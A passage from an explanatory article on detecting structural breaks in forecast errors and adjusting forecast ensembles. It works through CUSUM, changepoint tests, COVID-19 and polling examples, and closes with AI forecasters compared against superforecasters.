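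Past skill was an unreliable guide because different models did well at different stages of a wave. Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight, and found that they were largely unrelated to the next week's best weights. For deaths, by contrast, a few models were consistently good, so past performance was a stable basis for setting the weights.

In January 2022 the Hub capped any one model's weight at 30%. In a test on past forecasts, caps of 20% to 30% had greatly improved the trained ensemble's case forecasts, mainly near peaks. But the researchers chose the cap after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent, so they cautioned against treating that result as a real test. In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall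 left some countries with very few forecasts.

### Influenza forecasts since the pandemic

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub paused in May 2024 to update its infrastructure, and the CDC planned to resume weekly reports that autumn (*COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling*, a CDC page). The CDC has also coordinated influenza forecasts since 2013 through FluSight, which uses the plain median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applied the Hub's weighting formula, with the 30% cap, to three seasons of hospital admission forecasts. It tested means and medians, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. The table gives their scores for national forecasts relative to the plain median, so a score below 1 is better than the plain median.

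| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one trained version beat the plain median, but no version beat it in all three. A forecaster who chose the six-week median for its results in the first two seasons would have done worse than the plain median in the third, when admissions had several peaks. The two-week mean was the best version in 2024–25, but in 2022–23 its score was more than twice as bad as the plain median's. With six versions, it isn't surprising that at least one beat the plain median each season.

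The state forecasts are more encouraging, as both two-week versions beat the plain median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. But if each version had an even chance of winning each season, one of the six would win all three by luck fairly often.

The plain median's intervals were also too narrow, though much less so than in the worst weeks of the pandemic. Its 95% intervals for national admissions contained the outcome 81% of the time in 2022–23, when influenza arrived unusually early, and 91–92% of the time in the next two seasons.

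Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median until a trained version beats it more consistently. Trained weights would also be unavailable in the first weeks of each season, when forecasters need them most. The submitted models change from year to year, so last season's weights don't carry over, and new weights need a six-week training window.

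## How structural breaks are detected

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's researchers used a rule of thumb to decide when forecasts had become too unreliable to publish, and they chose the rule after seeing the failures. More formal statistical methods compare a forecaster's errors with those expected if nothing had changed. Some search a finished record for a break, and others update after every new outcome.

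Ten made-up errors help to show how several of them work. Each is a signed error divided by the forecaster's usual typical error, so a value of 1 is an ordinary miss:

0.4, −0.9, 0.7, −0.2, 1.6, 0.8, 2.1, 1.3, 0.6, 1.9

The first four values average zero and the last six average about 1.4, but no single value would give a forecaster much reason to worry.

### Searching a finished record

The simplest test is for a forecaster who already has a date in mind, such as the week a new variant arrived. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, credit it to the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. The forecaster fits one average to the whole record and adds up the squared distances from it, S. Then they fit separate averages before and after the date, which gives two smaller sums, S₁ and S₂. Splitting a record never makes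 the fit worse, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/q] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(T − 2q)]

T is the number of errors, and q is the number of quantities that may change at the break (here one, the average). With a break after the fourth error, S is 7.88, S₁ is 1.50 and S₂ is 1.79, so F is 4.59/0.41, or 11.2. If the average had not changed, F would exceed 5.3 only one time in twenty. The test assumes that the errors are independent and have the same spread before and after the break date.

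If a forecaster picks the date because the errors look different afterward, they have in effect tried every date, and the 5.3 no longer applies. Even when the date is chosen for a good reason, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces the usual solution when the break date is unknown to Richard Quandt, who proposed in 1960 to test every possible date and keep the largest statistic. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum gets by chance. For a shift in an average, the 5% threshold in large samples rises from 3.8 for a known date to about 8.7 for an unknown one. The Quandt–Andrews test checks whether a break occurred and also estimates its date, which in the example is after the fourth error, where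 F is largest.

Ten errors are too few for a large-sample threshold, however. Boldea and Hall recommend always finding the threshold with a bootstrap, which builds artificial records that have no break. The analyst averages the errors in the real record, multiplies each error's deviation from that average by a random number (for example, 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss), adds the average back and recalculates the largest F. After 400 or 1,000 rounds, a real F larger than 95% of the artificial ones counts as evidence of a break.

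A record can contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method fits each regime separately and chooses the break dates that minimize the total squared distance between the data and the fits. There are about 71 million ways to place five breaks among 100 observations, but only 5,050 possible segments, so a computer can score each segment once and then find the best combination. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst tests none against one, then one against two, and so on. Boldea and Hall suggest allowing at most five breaks and testing each step at the 1% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding to about 5%.

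Casini and Perron advise against applying this sequence mechanically, because it sometimes stops too early. A test for a single break can miss two breaks when the last regime resembles the first, since the averages before and after any one date are then similar. They recommend starting with a test of the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number of breaks up to a maximum.

All these tests are weakest at the end of the record, the part that matters most for the next forecast. Analysts usually require each regime to contain at least 15% of the observations. Eklund and colleagues put the share of the sample excluded at the end at 5% to 15%, and conclude that such tests cannot detect very recent breaks in real time. Repeating a test after each new outcome also makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64%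 of the time, so monitoring needs its own thresholds.

A real break can also be too small to matter for forecasting. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, test whether a forecast that uses only post-break data would beat one that ignores the break. When the break date is known, their test raises the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 7.00. Across a large collection of US economic series, they found that breaks important for forecasting were two to three times rarer than the Quandt–Andrews test suggested.

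### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits errors that arrive one at a time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps two running totals, one for errors that are too high and one for errors that are too low:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + z − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − z − k)

Here z is the latest standardised error and k is the allowance, the amount of error the chart ignores each time. An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a threshold h. With the usual settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the ten errors give:

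| Observation | Error z | Upper sum | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 (alarm) | 0 |

At observation 7, for example, the upper sum is 1.4 + 2.1 − 0.5 = 3.0. The alarm comes at the sixth observation after the shift. The chart also gives an estimate of the new average error, which is k plus the upper sum divided by the number of observations since that sum was last zero. Here that is 0.5 + 5.3/6, or about 1.4.

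The allowance determines which shifts the chart detects fastest. Bourazas (2026) recommends in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* setting it to half the size of the shift to be detected. Among all charts with the same rate of false alarms, this choice gives the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of that size. The right allowance for a shift of one standard deviation is therefore 0.5 standard deviations.

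The chart assumes that the forecaster knows the average and spread of the errors before the break, and that errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. Forecasters often have to estimate the spread from a short record.

### How long detection takes

Every such chart trades false alarms against delay. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the average number of observations before an alarm with the usual settings. If nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about every 465 observations. After a shift of one standard deviation, the alarm takes 10.4 observations on average. Converted into calendar time, the chapter's figures look very different for weekly forecasts, quarterly AI results and elections held every two years:

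| Shift, in standard deviations | Observations until alarm | Weekly forecasts | Quarterly AI results | Elections every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 9 years | 116 years | 930 years |
| 0.5 | 38 | 9 months | 9.5 years | 76 years |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10 weeks | 2.6 years | 21 years |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 weeks | 1 year | 8 years |
| 3 | 2.6 | under 3 weeks | 8 months | 5 years |

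These waits start with the first outcome after the break, which arrives later for forecasts made several weeks ahead.

A simpler rule that flags only single errors larger than three standard deviations takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It takes 2.0 to detect a shift of three standard deviations, slightly fewer than CUSUM. Adding up small errors, as CUSUM does, helps most when the shift is too small to stand out. A miss as large as the January 2021 forecast of COVID-19 cases is obvious without a chart.

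Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift to about 6 observations, by a standard approximation, but false alarms come about every 59 observations. That could be a good trade-off for elections, where 59 cycles is more than a century, but it is a poor one for weekly forecasts. Even at the usual threshold, separate weekly charts for each of 50 states would produce a false alarm about every nine weeks, if the states' errors were independent.

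Another option is to make the chart more sensitive when there is reason to suspect a break, such as just after pollsters change their methods. Starting both sums at half the threshold instead of zero cuts the average delay from 10.4 to 6.35 observations and shortens the gap between false alarms only from 465 to 430.

Errors in weekly forecasts come in runs, as the Hub's did, and runs push the sums up even when nothing has changed. If each week's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades at the same rate over longer gaps, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be if the errors were independent. False alarms then come far more often than the once every nine years calculated for independent errors.

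### Keeping several possible break dates open

CUSUM gives a yes or a no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that gives a probability for every possible date of the last break. They call the time since that break the run length. When a new error arrives, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. For each possible run length, it calculates how likely the new error is, given only the data since the supposed break.
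2. It multiplies each run length's probability by that likelihood and by the chance that the run continues, and adds one to the run length.
3. It multiplies the same terms by the chance of a break instead, adds them all up, and assigns the total to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The forecaster must supply the chance of a break, called the hazard. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the expected gap between breaks. The method also assumes that data within a regime are independent draws from one distribution and that the old regime gives no information about the new one.

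Suppose errors have long averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average after a break would be drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2. If λ is 10, the next error has a 0.1 probability of starting a new regime. An error of 2.5 has a likelihood of 0.018 under the old regime and 0.096 under a new one. Multiplying each likelihood by the probability of its regime gives 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.016 and 0.1 × 0.096 = 0.0096, so the probability that a break came just before this error is 0.0096 / (0.016 + 0.0096), or about 38%. A second error of 2.0 raises the probability of a recent break to 79%.

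If λ is 50, the same two errors give only 10% and then 40%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts (2022)* uses λ to adjust sensitivity. A poor choice of λ matters less with hundreds of observations and several breaks, but the polling record is much shorter, so the choice can determine the result.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of stock returns and a century of coal-mine disasters. In the well data, the probable run length dropped to zero at points that matched abrupt changes in the rock. The method's predictions also became less certain immediately after each break, because it had few measurements from the new regime. A forecaster using the method gets these more cautious predictions without having to decide whether a break has occurred.

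### Testing the forecasts instead of the model

The methods so far test for a change in an average or some other quantity in a model. The economist Barbara Rossi argues that such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. A model's response to interest rates could change without affecting the forecast if rates stay close to their average. A more volatile economy could make forecasts worse without changing the model's coefficients.

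Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, therefore test the losses, meaning the penalties that a scoring rule such as squared error assigns to each forecast. They define a surprise loss as the loss on a new forecast minus the average loss over the earlier sample on which the forecaster fitted the model. If the model is still reliable, surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic for n new forecasts is

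t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

where σ̂ is an estimate of the variability of the losses that allows for the limited size of both samples. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level.

Suppose 100 weekly forecasts had an average squared error of 4, and the next 25 averaged 7. If the weekly squared errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5, σ̂ is 5 × √(1 + 25/100), or 5.6. The statistic is √25 × (7 − 4)/5.6, or 2.7, which is strong evidence of a breakdown.

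Unlike most break tests, the test allows the inputs' behaviour to change over time, but its theory requires many outcomes both before and after the split. The test doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Casini and Perron note that losses can rise because shocks have become larger, so a detected failure doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster should abandon the model.

The test also requires a date at which to split the record, and it loses much of its power if the forecasts broke down at a different time. One remedy is again to try many dates and keep the largest statistic. Casini and Perron describe a version that compares neighbouring blocks of forecasts, which detects short-lived failures better than one long average does.

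### Testing the polling errors

A CUSUM chart of US polling errors needs one signed error per election. Up to 2024, the table uses AAPOR's averages, which cover state polls in presidential years before 2024, Senate and governor's polls in 2018, and all polls in 2022 and 2024. For 2026, it uses Morris's average across races. The chart leaves out the midterms from 1998 to 2014. A positive error means the polls overstated Democrats. The chart uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical error in the presidential elections from 2000 to 2012.

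| Election | Signed error, in points | Standardised error | Upper sum, all ten elections | Upper sum, presidential years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −1.9 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2004 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | −2.3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | +3.0 | +2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.1 | |
| 2020 | +4.3 | +2.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 2.5 | |
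| 2024 | +2.7 | +1.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 (alarm) |
| 2026 | −3.5 | −2.3 | 1.0 | |

The chart never raises an alarm when it includes all ten elections. The accurate midterm polls of 2018 and 2022 each lower the upper sum, and the 2026 miss reduces it to almost zero. When the chart includes only presidential years, it raises an alarm in November 2024, after three misses in the same direction. That alarm is marginal, because an error of 2.4 points in 2024 instead of 2.7 would have left the sum just below the threshold of 5.

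The missing midterms could change these dates. The 2014 midterm matters most because it comes immediately before the run of positive errors. If the upper sum was at zero before that election, a 2014 error of +2.5 points would trigger the ten-election alarm in 2024, and an error of +3.1 points would trigger it in 2020.

The standard deviation matters at least as much. It is estimated from four elections, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.4 points. If it were 2 points instead of 1.5, the presidential chart would have reached only 3.5 by 2024.

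After the 2024 alarm, the CUSUM formula gives a new average error of 3.3 points in the Democrats' favour. A forecaster who subtracted that from the Democrats' 9-point lead in the 2026 national House polls would have predicted a win by 5.7 points. They won by about 14, so the correction would have increased the miss from 5 points to more than 8. Strictly, an alarm from presidential elections only justifies correcting presidential polls. But Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes Marc Novicoff of the Atlantic as saying that Democratic voters read the midterm polls with 2016 and 2024 in mind and braced for disappointment.

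A more sensitive chart would have done no better. With a threshold of 3, the ten-election chart raises its alarm in 2020 and estimates a lasting error of 2.5 points. Subtracting that from every later poll would have reduced the error in 2024 from +2.7 to +0.2, but increased it in 2022 from −0.6 to −3.1 and in 2026 from −3.5 to −6.0.

In August 2026, Morris evaluated a simpler rule, which predicts that polls will err in the same direction as their average error over the previous eight years. The rule had predicted the right direction in ten of fourteen cycles since 1998, a record that coin tosses would match or beat about 9% of the time. Morris still judged past bias a strikingly poor predictor of the next miss. The rule then failed in 2026, and coin tosses would match or beat its new record of ten out of fifteen about 15% of the time.

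The other tests do not find a break either. With data up to 2024, the Quandt–Andrews search places the most likely break after 2012, with an F of only 5.1. Adding 2026 cuts F to 1.4. The Giacomini–Rossi statistic, which compares squared errors since 2016 with those before, rises from 1.2 to 1.5 when 2026 is added, still below the critical value of 1.645.

The two results differ because squaring an error removes its direction. The 2026 error cancels part of the earlier pattern in the signed errors but adds another large miss to the squared errors. If either reading is right, the more plausible one seems to be that polls have been less accurate since 2016 without leaning reliably toward one party. That would justify wider ranges for future forecasts, but ten elections are too few to establish this reading.

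### What more outcomes would be needed to show

Tests of past errors cannot detect a break until it has produced errors. At the end of 2015, for example, polling errors showed no sign of the problem that surfaced in 2016.

With few outcomes, a test also can't separate a lasting shift from a temporary one. After the 2024 election, at least three explanations fit the polling errors. Polls might now always overstate Democrats, they might do so only when Trump was on the ballot, or they might have missed in the same direction three times by chance. The first explanation would justify subtracting two or three points from the Democrats' lead in 2026 polls, while the other two would justify leaving the polls alone.

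Results from the two midterms since 2016 supported leaving the polls unadjusted, and that would have been the better choice. But none of the three explanations predicted that the polls would err by 3.5 points in the opposite direction, understating Democrats. That error could be the start of another regime. If an error of the same size and direction recurs in 2028 and 2030, the lower sum will rise from 1.8 to 3.7 and then to 5.5, triggering the alarm in November 2030.

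How quickly a break must be detected depends on how long the new regime lasts. Even with weekly outcomes, a shift of one standard deviation takes ten weeks to detect, and an epidemic wave may have turned by then. If it has, a correction based on the alarm would make the forecasts worse, as it would have for the polls in 2026.

### Signals that come before the errors

Forecasters can also watch for changes in whatever produces the forecasts, instead of waiting for outcomes. Giacomini and Rossi tried this formally by relating surprise losses to economic conditions. In their study of models that forecast US inflation from unemployment, the volatility of inflation and changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour both helped to predict breakdowns. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single economic relationship with a long history. Forecasters with only one or two past breakdowns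 have almost no data to estimate such a link from.

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is the easiest signal to collect, but its record is mixed. The one COVID-19 model that diverged from the others at the start of the Delta wave was right, while other outliers came from odd data or software errors. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the members share, such as the one in the 2024 polls.

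A second kind of warning is an input outside its historical range. Almost any long record has some input at a new extreme, so these warnings are useful only when there is a known way for the input to cause forecast error. The widening gap in voting preference between graduates and other voters before the 2016 election was a useful warning because pollsters could calculate how far an excess of graduates would move a poll. The earlier collapse in survey response rates was a false alarm.

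Changes in measurement methods are often public, and forecasters can know of them months before any outcome. Morris based the September 2026 warning on one such change, the spread of past-vote weighting. But past-vote weighting had made the 2024 polls more accurate, so its spread alone was no reason to expect trouble. The warning also depended on an argument about how the method would perform in a midterm.

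Bayesian changepoint detection can take this kind of evidence into account through the hazard. A forecaster who learns that most pollsters have changed their weighting can raise the hazard before the next election, say from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. In the earlier example, that change increased the probability of a recent break after the same two errors from 40% to 79%. How far to raise the hazard is a judgement, but the forecaster can write it down before the results arrive.

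## Adjusting an ensemble after a suspected break

A forecaster who suspects a break can change the members' weights, stop using old data, correct for recent errors or widen the forecast's range. Each change can help if the break is real but makes the forecast somewhat less accurate if it isn't, so the forecaster needs to know how large the gain and the loss could be.

### Optimal weights for two forecasts

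The standard formula for weighting forecasts comes from a 1969 paper by the economists Bates and Granger. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. The weight on the first forecast that gives the smallest expected squared error is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the other forecast gets 1 − w. If the typical errors are 2 and 3 points and ρ is 0.2, w is (9 − 1.2)/(13 − 2.4), or 0.74. The combination then has an expected squared error of 3.26, compared with 3.85 for a plain average and 4 for the better forecast alone.

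These weights stop being optimal when any of the three inputs changes:

| Expected squared error | Old weights (74% and 26%) | Equal weights | New optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.26 | 3.85 | 3.26 |
| The better forecaster's typical error doubles to 4 | 10.22 | 7.45 | 6.84 |
| The correlation rises to 0.8 | 4.66 | 5.65 | 3.81 |

The old weights do worst when the better forecaster deteriorates, because they rely on that forecaster most. When the correlation rises instead, the optimal weights become 124% for the better forecaster and −24% for the worse one. The negative weight cancels some of the error because the worse forecaster tends to err in the same direction as the better one, but by more. If the correlation later falls back to 0.2, those weights give an expected squared error of 5.90, much higher than a plain average would.

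### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the members' error variances and covariances. Lee and Seregina explain that with more than two members, the optimal weights come from the inverse of the matrix of these values, where each member's weight is proportional to its row total. Their study of the European Central Bank's survey included 59 forecasters of economic growth, so there were 1,770 variances and covariances to estimate from 20 to 50 quarters of data.

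If errors follow a bell curve and their distribution stays the same, estimating the weights of k unbiased forecasters from T outcomes multiplies the smallest achievable expected squared error by (T − 1)/(T − k). In the two-forecaster example, estimated weights need at least eight outcomes to beat a plain average. With ten forecasters and 20 outcomes, the expected squared error is 1.9 times the minimum.

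Economists call the success of plain averages the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) offers explanations besides estimation error. Breaks make weights based on old data wrong, and analysts usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, so the remaining members deserve similar weights anyway. Qian and colleagues therefore doubt that the plain average is as robust as its reputation suggests, since it can do badly if poor forecasts stay in the pool or if one member is so good that the others only dilute it. They suggest treating the plain average as one more candidate forecast and weighting it by its past performance.

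Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, simulated several kinds of break and found that no single weighting method was best for all of them. With 30 equally accurate forecasters, the squared error of some adaptive methods could be five to ten times that of the plain average. Zhao recommends excluding persistently poor forecasters, averaging similar ones into groups, and weighting only the groups. This seems sensible because it leaves far fewer weights to estimate. Results from the COVID-19 ensembles are consistent with Zhao's findings. Trained weights improved forecasts of deaths, where the same models stayed accurate, but worsened forecasts of cases, where they did not.

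### How much old data to keep

Whatever a forecaster estimates, they have to decide how far back to look. Data from before a break bias the estimate, but discarding them leaves fewer observations, which makes it noisier. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, work through the simplest case, where the forecast is the average of the last W observations and n of those came after the break. If the true average shifted by λ standard deviations, the expected squared error, in units of the noise variance, is

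1 + [λ(W − n)/W]² + 1/W

If a forecast is the average of the last W independent observations, its expected squared error, in units of the noise variance, is 1 + b² + 1/W, where 1 is the noise in the next observation, b is the bias from data before the break, and 1/W is the estimation error. With 100 observations, ten of them after a shift of half a standard deviation, the expected error is 1.21 using all the data and 1.10 using only the last ten observations. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, using all the data is better (1.06 against 1.10). The two methods have equal error when the shift is a third of a standard deviation.

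Boot and Pick built their stricter test around this break-even point. In this example, if the break date were known, an estimated shift of 0.65 standard deviations would be significant under an ordinary test, while their test requires 0.88.

Forecasters can still use data from before a break. M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that the best window often includes some of it. For the half-standard-deviation shift, that window contains the ten new observations and two or three old ones. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (2013), Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich instead keep every observation and give new ones more weight. In the example, each new observation counts 23.5 times as much as an old one, so the ten new ones get 72% of the total weight.

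Their calculations for this example are below, as a share of the squared error from weighting all 100 observations equally. Lower is better.

| Method | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | What the forecaster must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights on old and new data | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.26 | Date and size of the break |
| Best single window | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.26 | Date and size of the break |
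| New data only | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.26 | Date of the break |
| Average across windows | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 | Neither |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | Neither |

To average across windows, the forecaster makes one forecast from the last five observations, another from the last six, and so on up to all 100, then averages the 96 forecasts. Exponential smoothing gives each observation less weight than the one after it (here 5% less).

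Averaging across windows looks mediocre in the table, but it adds little error when there was no break. Pesaran and Pick calculate that it raises the expected squared error by only 0.008 of the noise variance in that case, and lowers it by 0.31 if the mean shifted by one standard deviation ten observations ago. The methods at the top of the table lose much of their advantage when the forecaster has to estimate the break date. In Pesaran and Pick's simulations, averaging across windows beat using only the data after an estimated break, except when the shift reached a full standard deviation. Pesaran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forecast growth in nine industrial economies. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, and the largest gains came from weights that treated every possible date as equally likely.

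### Forecasts that return to an old average

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have long argued that shifts in the average level of a series are a major cause of forecast failure. Many models predict that a series will move back toward its long-run average. If the average shifts, such a model still predicts a return to the old one, so it keeps missing in the same direction.

Suppose a model predicts that a series will move halfway back to its average of 10 each month, and the true average rises to 14. With the series at 14, the model predicts 12 for the next month. The outcome is about 14, so the model predicts 12 again. Its four-month forecast is 10.25, which is even further off. If every member of an ensemble learned the old average, combining their forecasts doesn't help.

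One remedy is an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Another is to drop the model and predict that the next value will equal the latest one. If the monthly noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared errors are:

| One-month forecast | No shift | Some time after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model as fitted | 1 | 5 |
| Model plus its latest error | 2 | 2 |
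| Latest value | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The correction removes the bias but adds last month's noise to the forecast, so it doubles the expected squared error when nothing has changed. In this example, the full correction helps on average if the chance of a shift is above 25%. A forecaster who is unsure whether a shift has occurred can correct partially. If the chance is 50%, adding two-thirds of the latest error gives an expected squared error of 1.67, compared with 2 for the full correction and 3 for none.

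Using the latest value as the forecast works well here because the series changes slowly. It would do worse with a series that is mostly noise, and it always lags behind a series with a trend. The naive baseline that beat most teams at forecasting COVID-19 cases was this kind of forecast.

These corrections assume that the shift lasts. The error in US polls did not last, so correcting the 2026 polls for earlier misses would have made them worse. Averaging across windows is more cautious, but it would have failed too. In the nine elections from 2000 to 2024 used for the charts above, the average error favoured the Democrats in every window, from 2024 alone to all nine elections. Averaging the nine windows gives a correction of 1.5 points, which would have increased the average miss in 2026 from 3.5 points to 5.0.

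### Weights that follow a switch

If different members are best at different times, a forecaster can let the weights adapt. The computer scientists Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a simple method in 1998, called the fixed-share algorithm. For forecasts of whether events will happen, it works like this:

1. Give every member the same weight, and forecast the weighted average of their probabilities.
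2. After each outcome, multiply each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what happened, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a fixed share α of each member's weight and divide it equally among the other members.

With step 2 alone, a poor forecaster's weight would eventually fall close to zero and would take a long time to recover if that forecaster became the best. Step 3 prevents this by setting a minimum weight, which is 5% with three members and α = 0.1. The share α plays much the same role as the hazard in Bayesian changepoint detection, since it is roughly a guess at how often the best member changes.

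In the example below, Ana gives a probability of 0.8 to the actual outcome in each of the first five rounds, and Ben does the same in the next five. Ana and Ben give it 0.3 in their other rounds, and Cara gives it 0.3 in every round.

| After round | Ana | Ben | Cara | Ben's weight without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 54% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| 5 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
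| 6 | 67% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 7 | 47% | 41% | 12% | 5% |
| 8 | 29% | 60% | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 12% | 80% | 9% | 50% |

In round 6, for example, Ana's weight of 83% is multiplied by 0.3 and Ben's 8% by 0.8. Rescaling gives Ben 19%, and the sharing step raises this to 21%. Ben overtakes Ana three rounds after the switch. Without step 3, the two are still tied after five rounds.

Probability forecasts are usually scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is how far a method's score falls below that of someone who always followed the right member. Over the ten rounds, the total penalty is 3.8 for fixed-share, 5.3 without the sharing step and 5.4 for a plain average. But if Ana had stayed the best for all ten rounds, sharing would have raised the penalty from 1.1 to 1.9.

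Fixed-share also has a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. For n members, T rounds and s switches, the penalty is never more than

ln n + s × ln((n − 1)/α) + (T − 1 − s) × ln(1/(1 − α))

In the example, this is 4.9. Because the number of members appears only inside logarithms, a large pool weakens the guarantee only slightly. Similar guarantees hold for other scoring rules, including squared error on a bounded scale.

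A different approach is to learn a separate set of weights for each regime. In *Optimal Forecast Combination under Regime Switching*, Elliott and Timmermann let the weights depend on a hidden state that switches over time, and report that this worked well for a variety of economic variables. Such a model can return to the weights it learned in an earlier recession, while fixed-share has to learn them again. But it needs past data from each regime, so it suits recessions better than changes without precedent.

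Lee and Seregina split the errors of forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey into a common part and individual parts, and estimated separate weights for each regime. This method was always among the best for growth and inflation, which broke sharply after the financial crisis and the pandemic. For unemployment, which had no strong breaks, a version with constant weights did better. Lee and Seregina deal only with breaks that have already occurred, not with ones that might come during the forecast period.

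### When every member is wrong

The fixed-share guarantee compares the ensemble with the best sequence of its own members. If all of them overstate a candidate by five points, even the best one will be off by about five points. A weighted average with no negative weights lies between its lowest and highest members. In 2026, for example, even putting all the weight on the Strength In Numbers poll would have understated the Democrats' lead in the House vote by about two points.

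Forecasters can widen the forecast's range to allow for shared error. Suppose the shared error of a polling average normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but there is a 20% chance that a break has raised it to 4. The 95% range then grows from ±2.9 points to ±4.7, and the chance that a candidate with a five-point lead loses rises from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 47.

The interval score penalizes both wide ranges and misses, so lower is better. Widening the range raises the expected score from 7.0 to 9.4 if nothing has changed, but cuts it from 48.9 to 28.3 if the break is real. Widening is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a break is above about 10%. It doesn't move the centre of the forecast, so it can't make the centre more accurate or push it in the wrong direction.

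The other response is to add members whose errors differ from the existing members' errors. The Bates–Granger formula gives the less accurate of two forecasts a positive weight if the correlation between their errors is below σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. A new member with errors 50% larger than the ensemble's would still help if the correlation were below 0.67.

Adding more members helps much less. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that averaging the 28 models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub would have reduced the error by 97% if they had been unbiased and independent. The actual reduction was 34%, about what one and a half independent models would achieve. For case forecasts, the models fell into a few families, with correlations often above 0.95 within a family and much weaker between families.

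### AI forecasters as new members

Large language models are an obvious source of new members because they now forecast well and cost little to run. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters (people selected for an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments) on the institute's running test of AI forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, had already objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the human baseline dates from a single round in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable over time. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from live questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of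 the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points.

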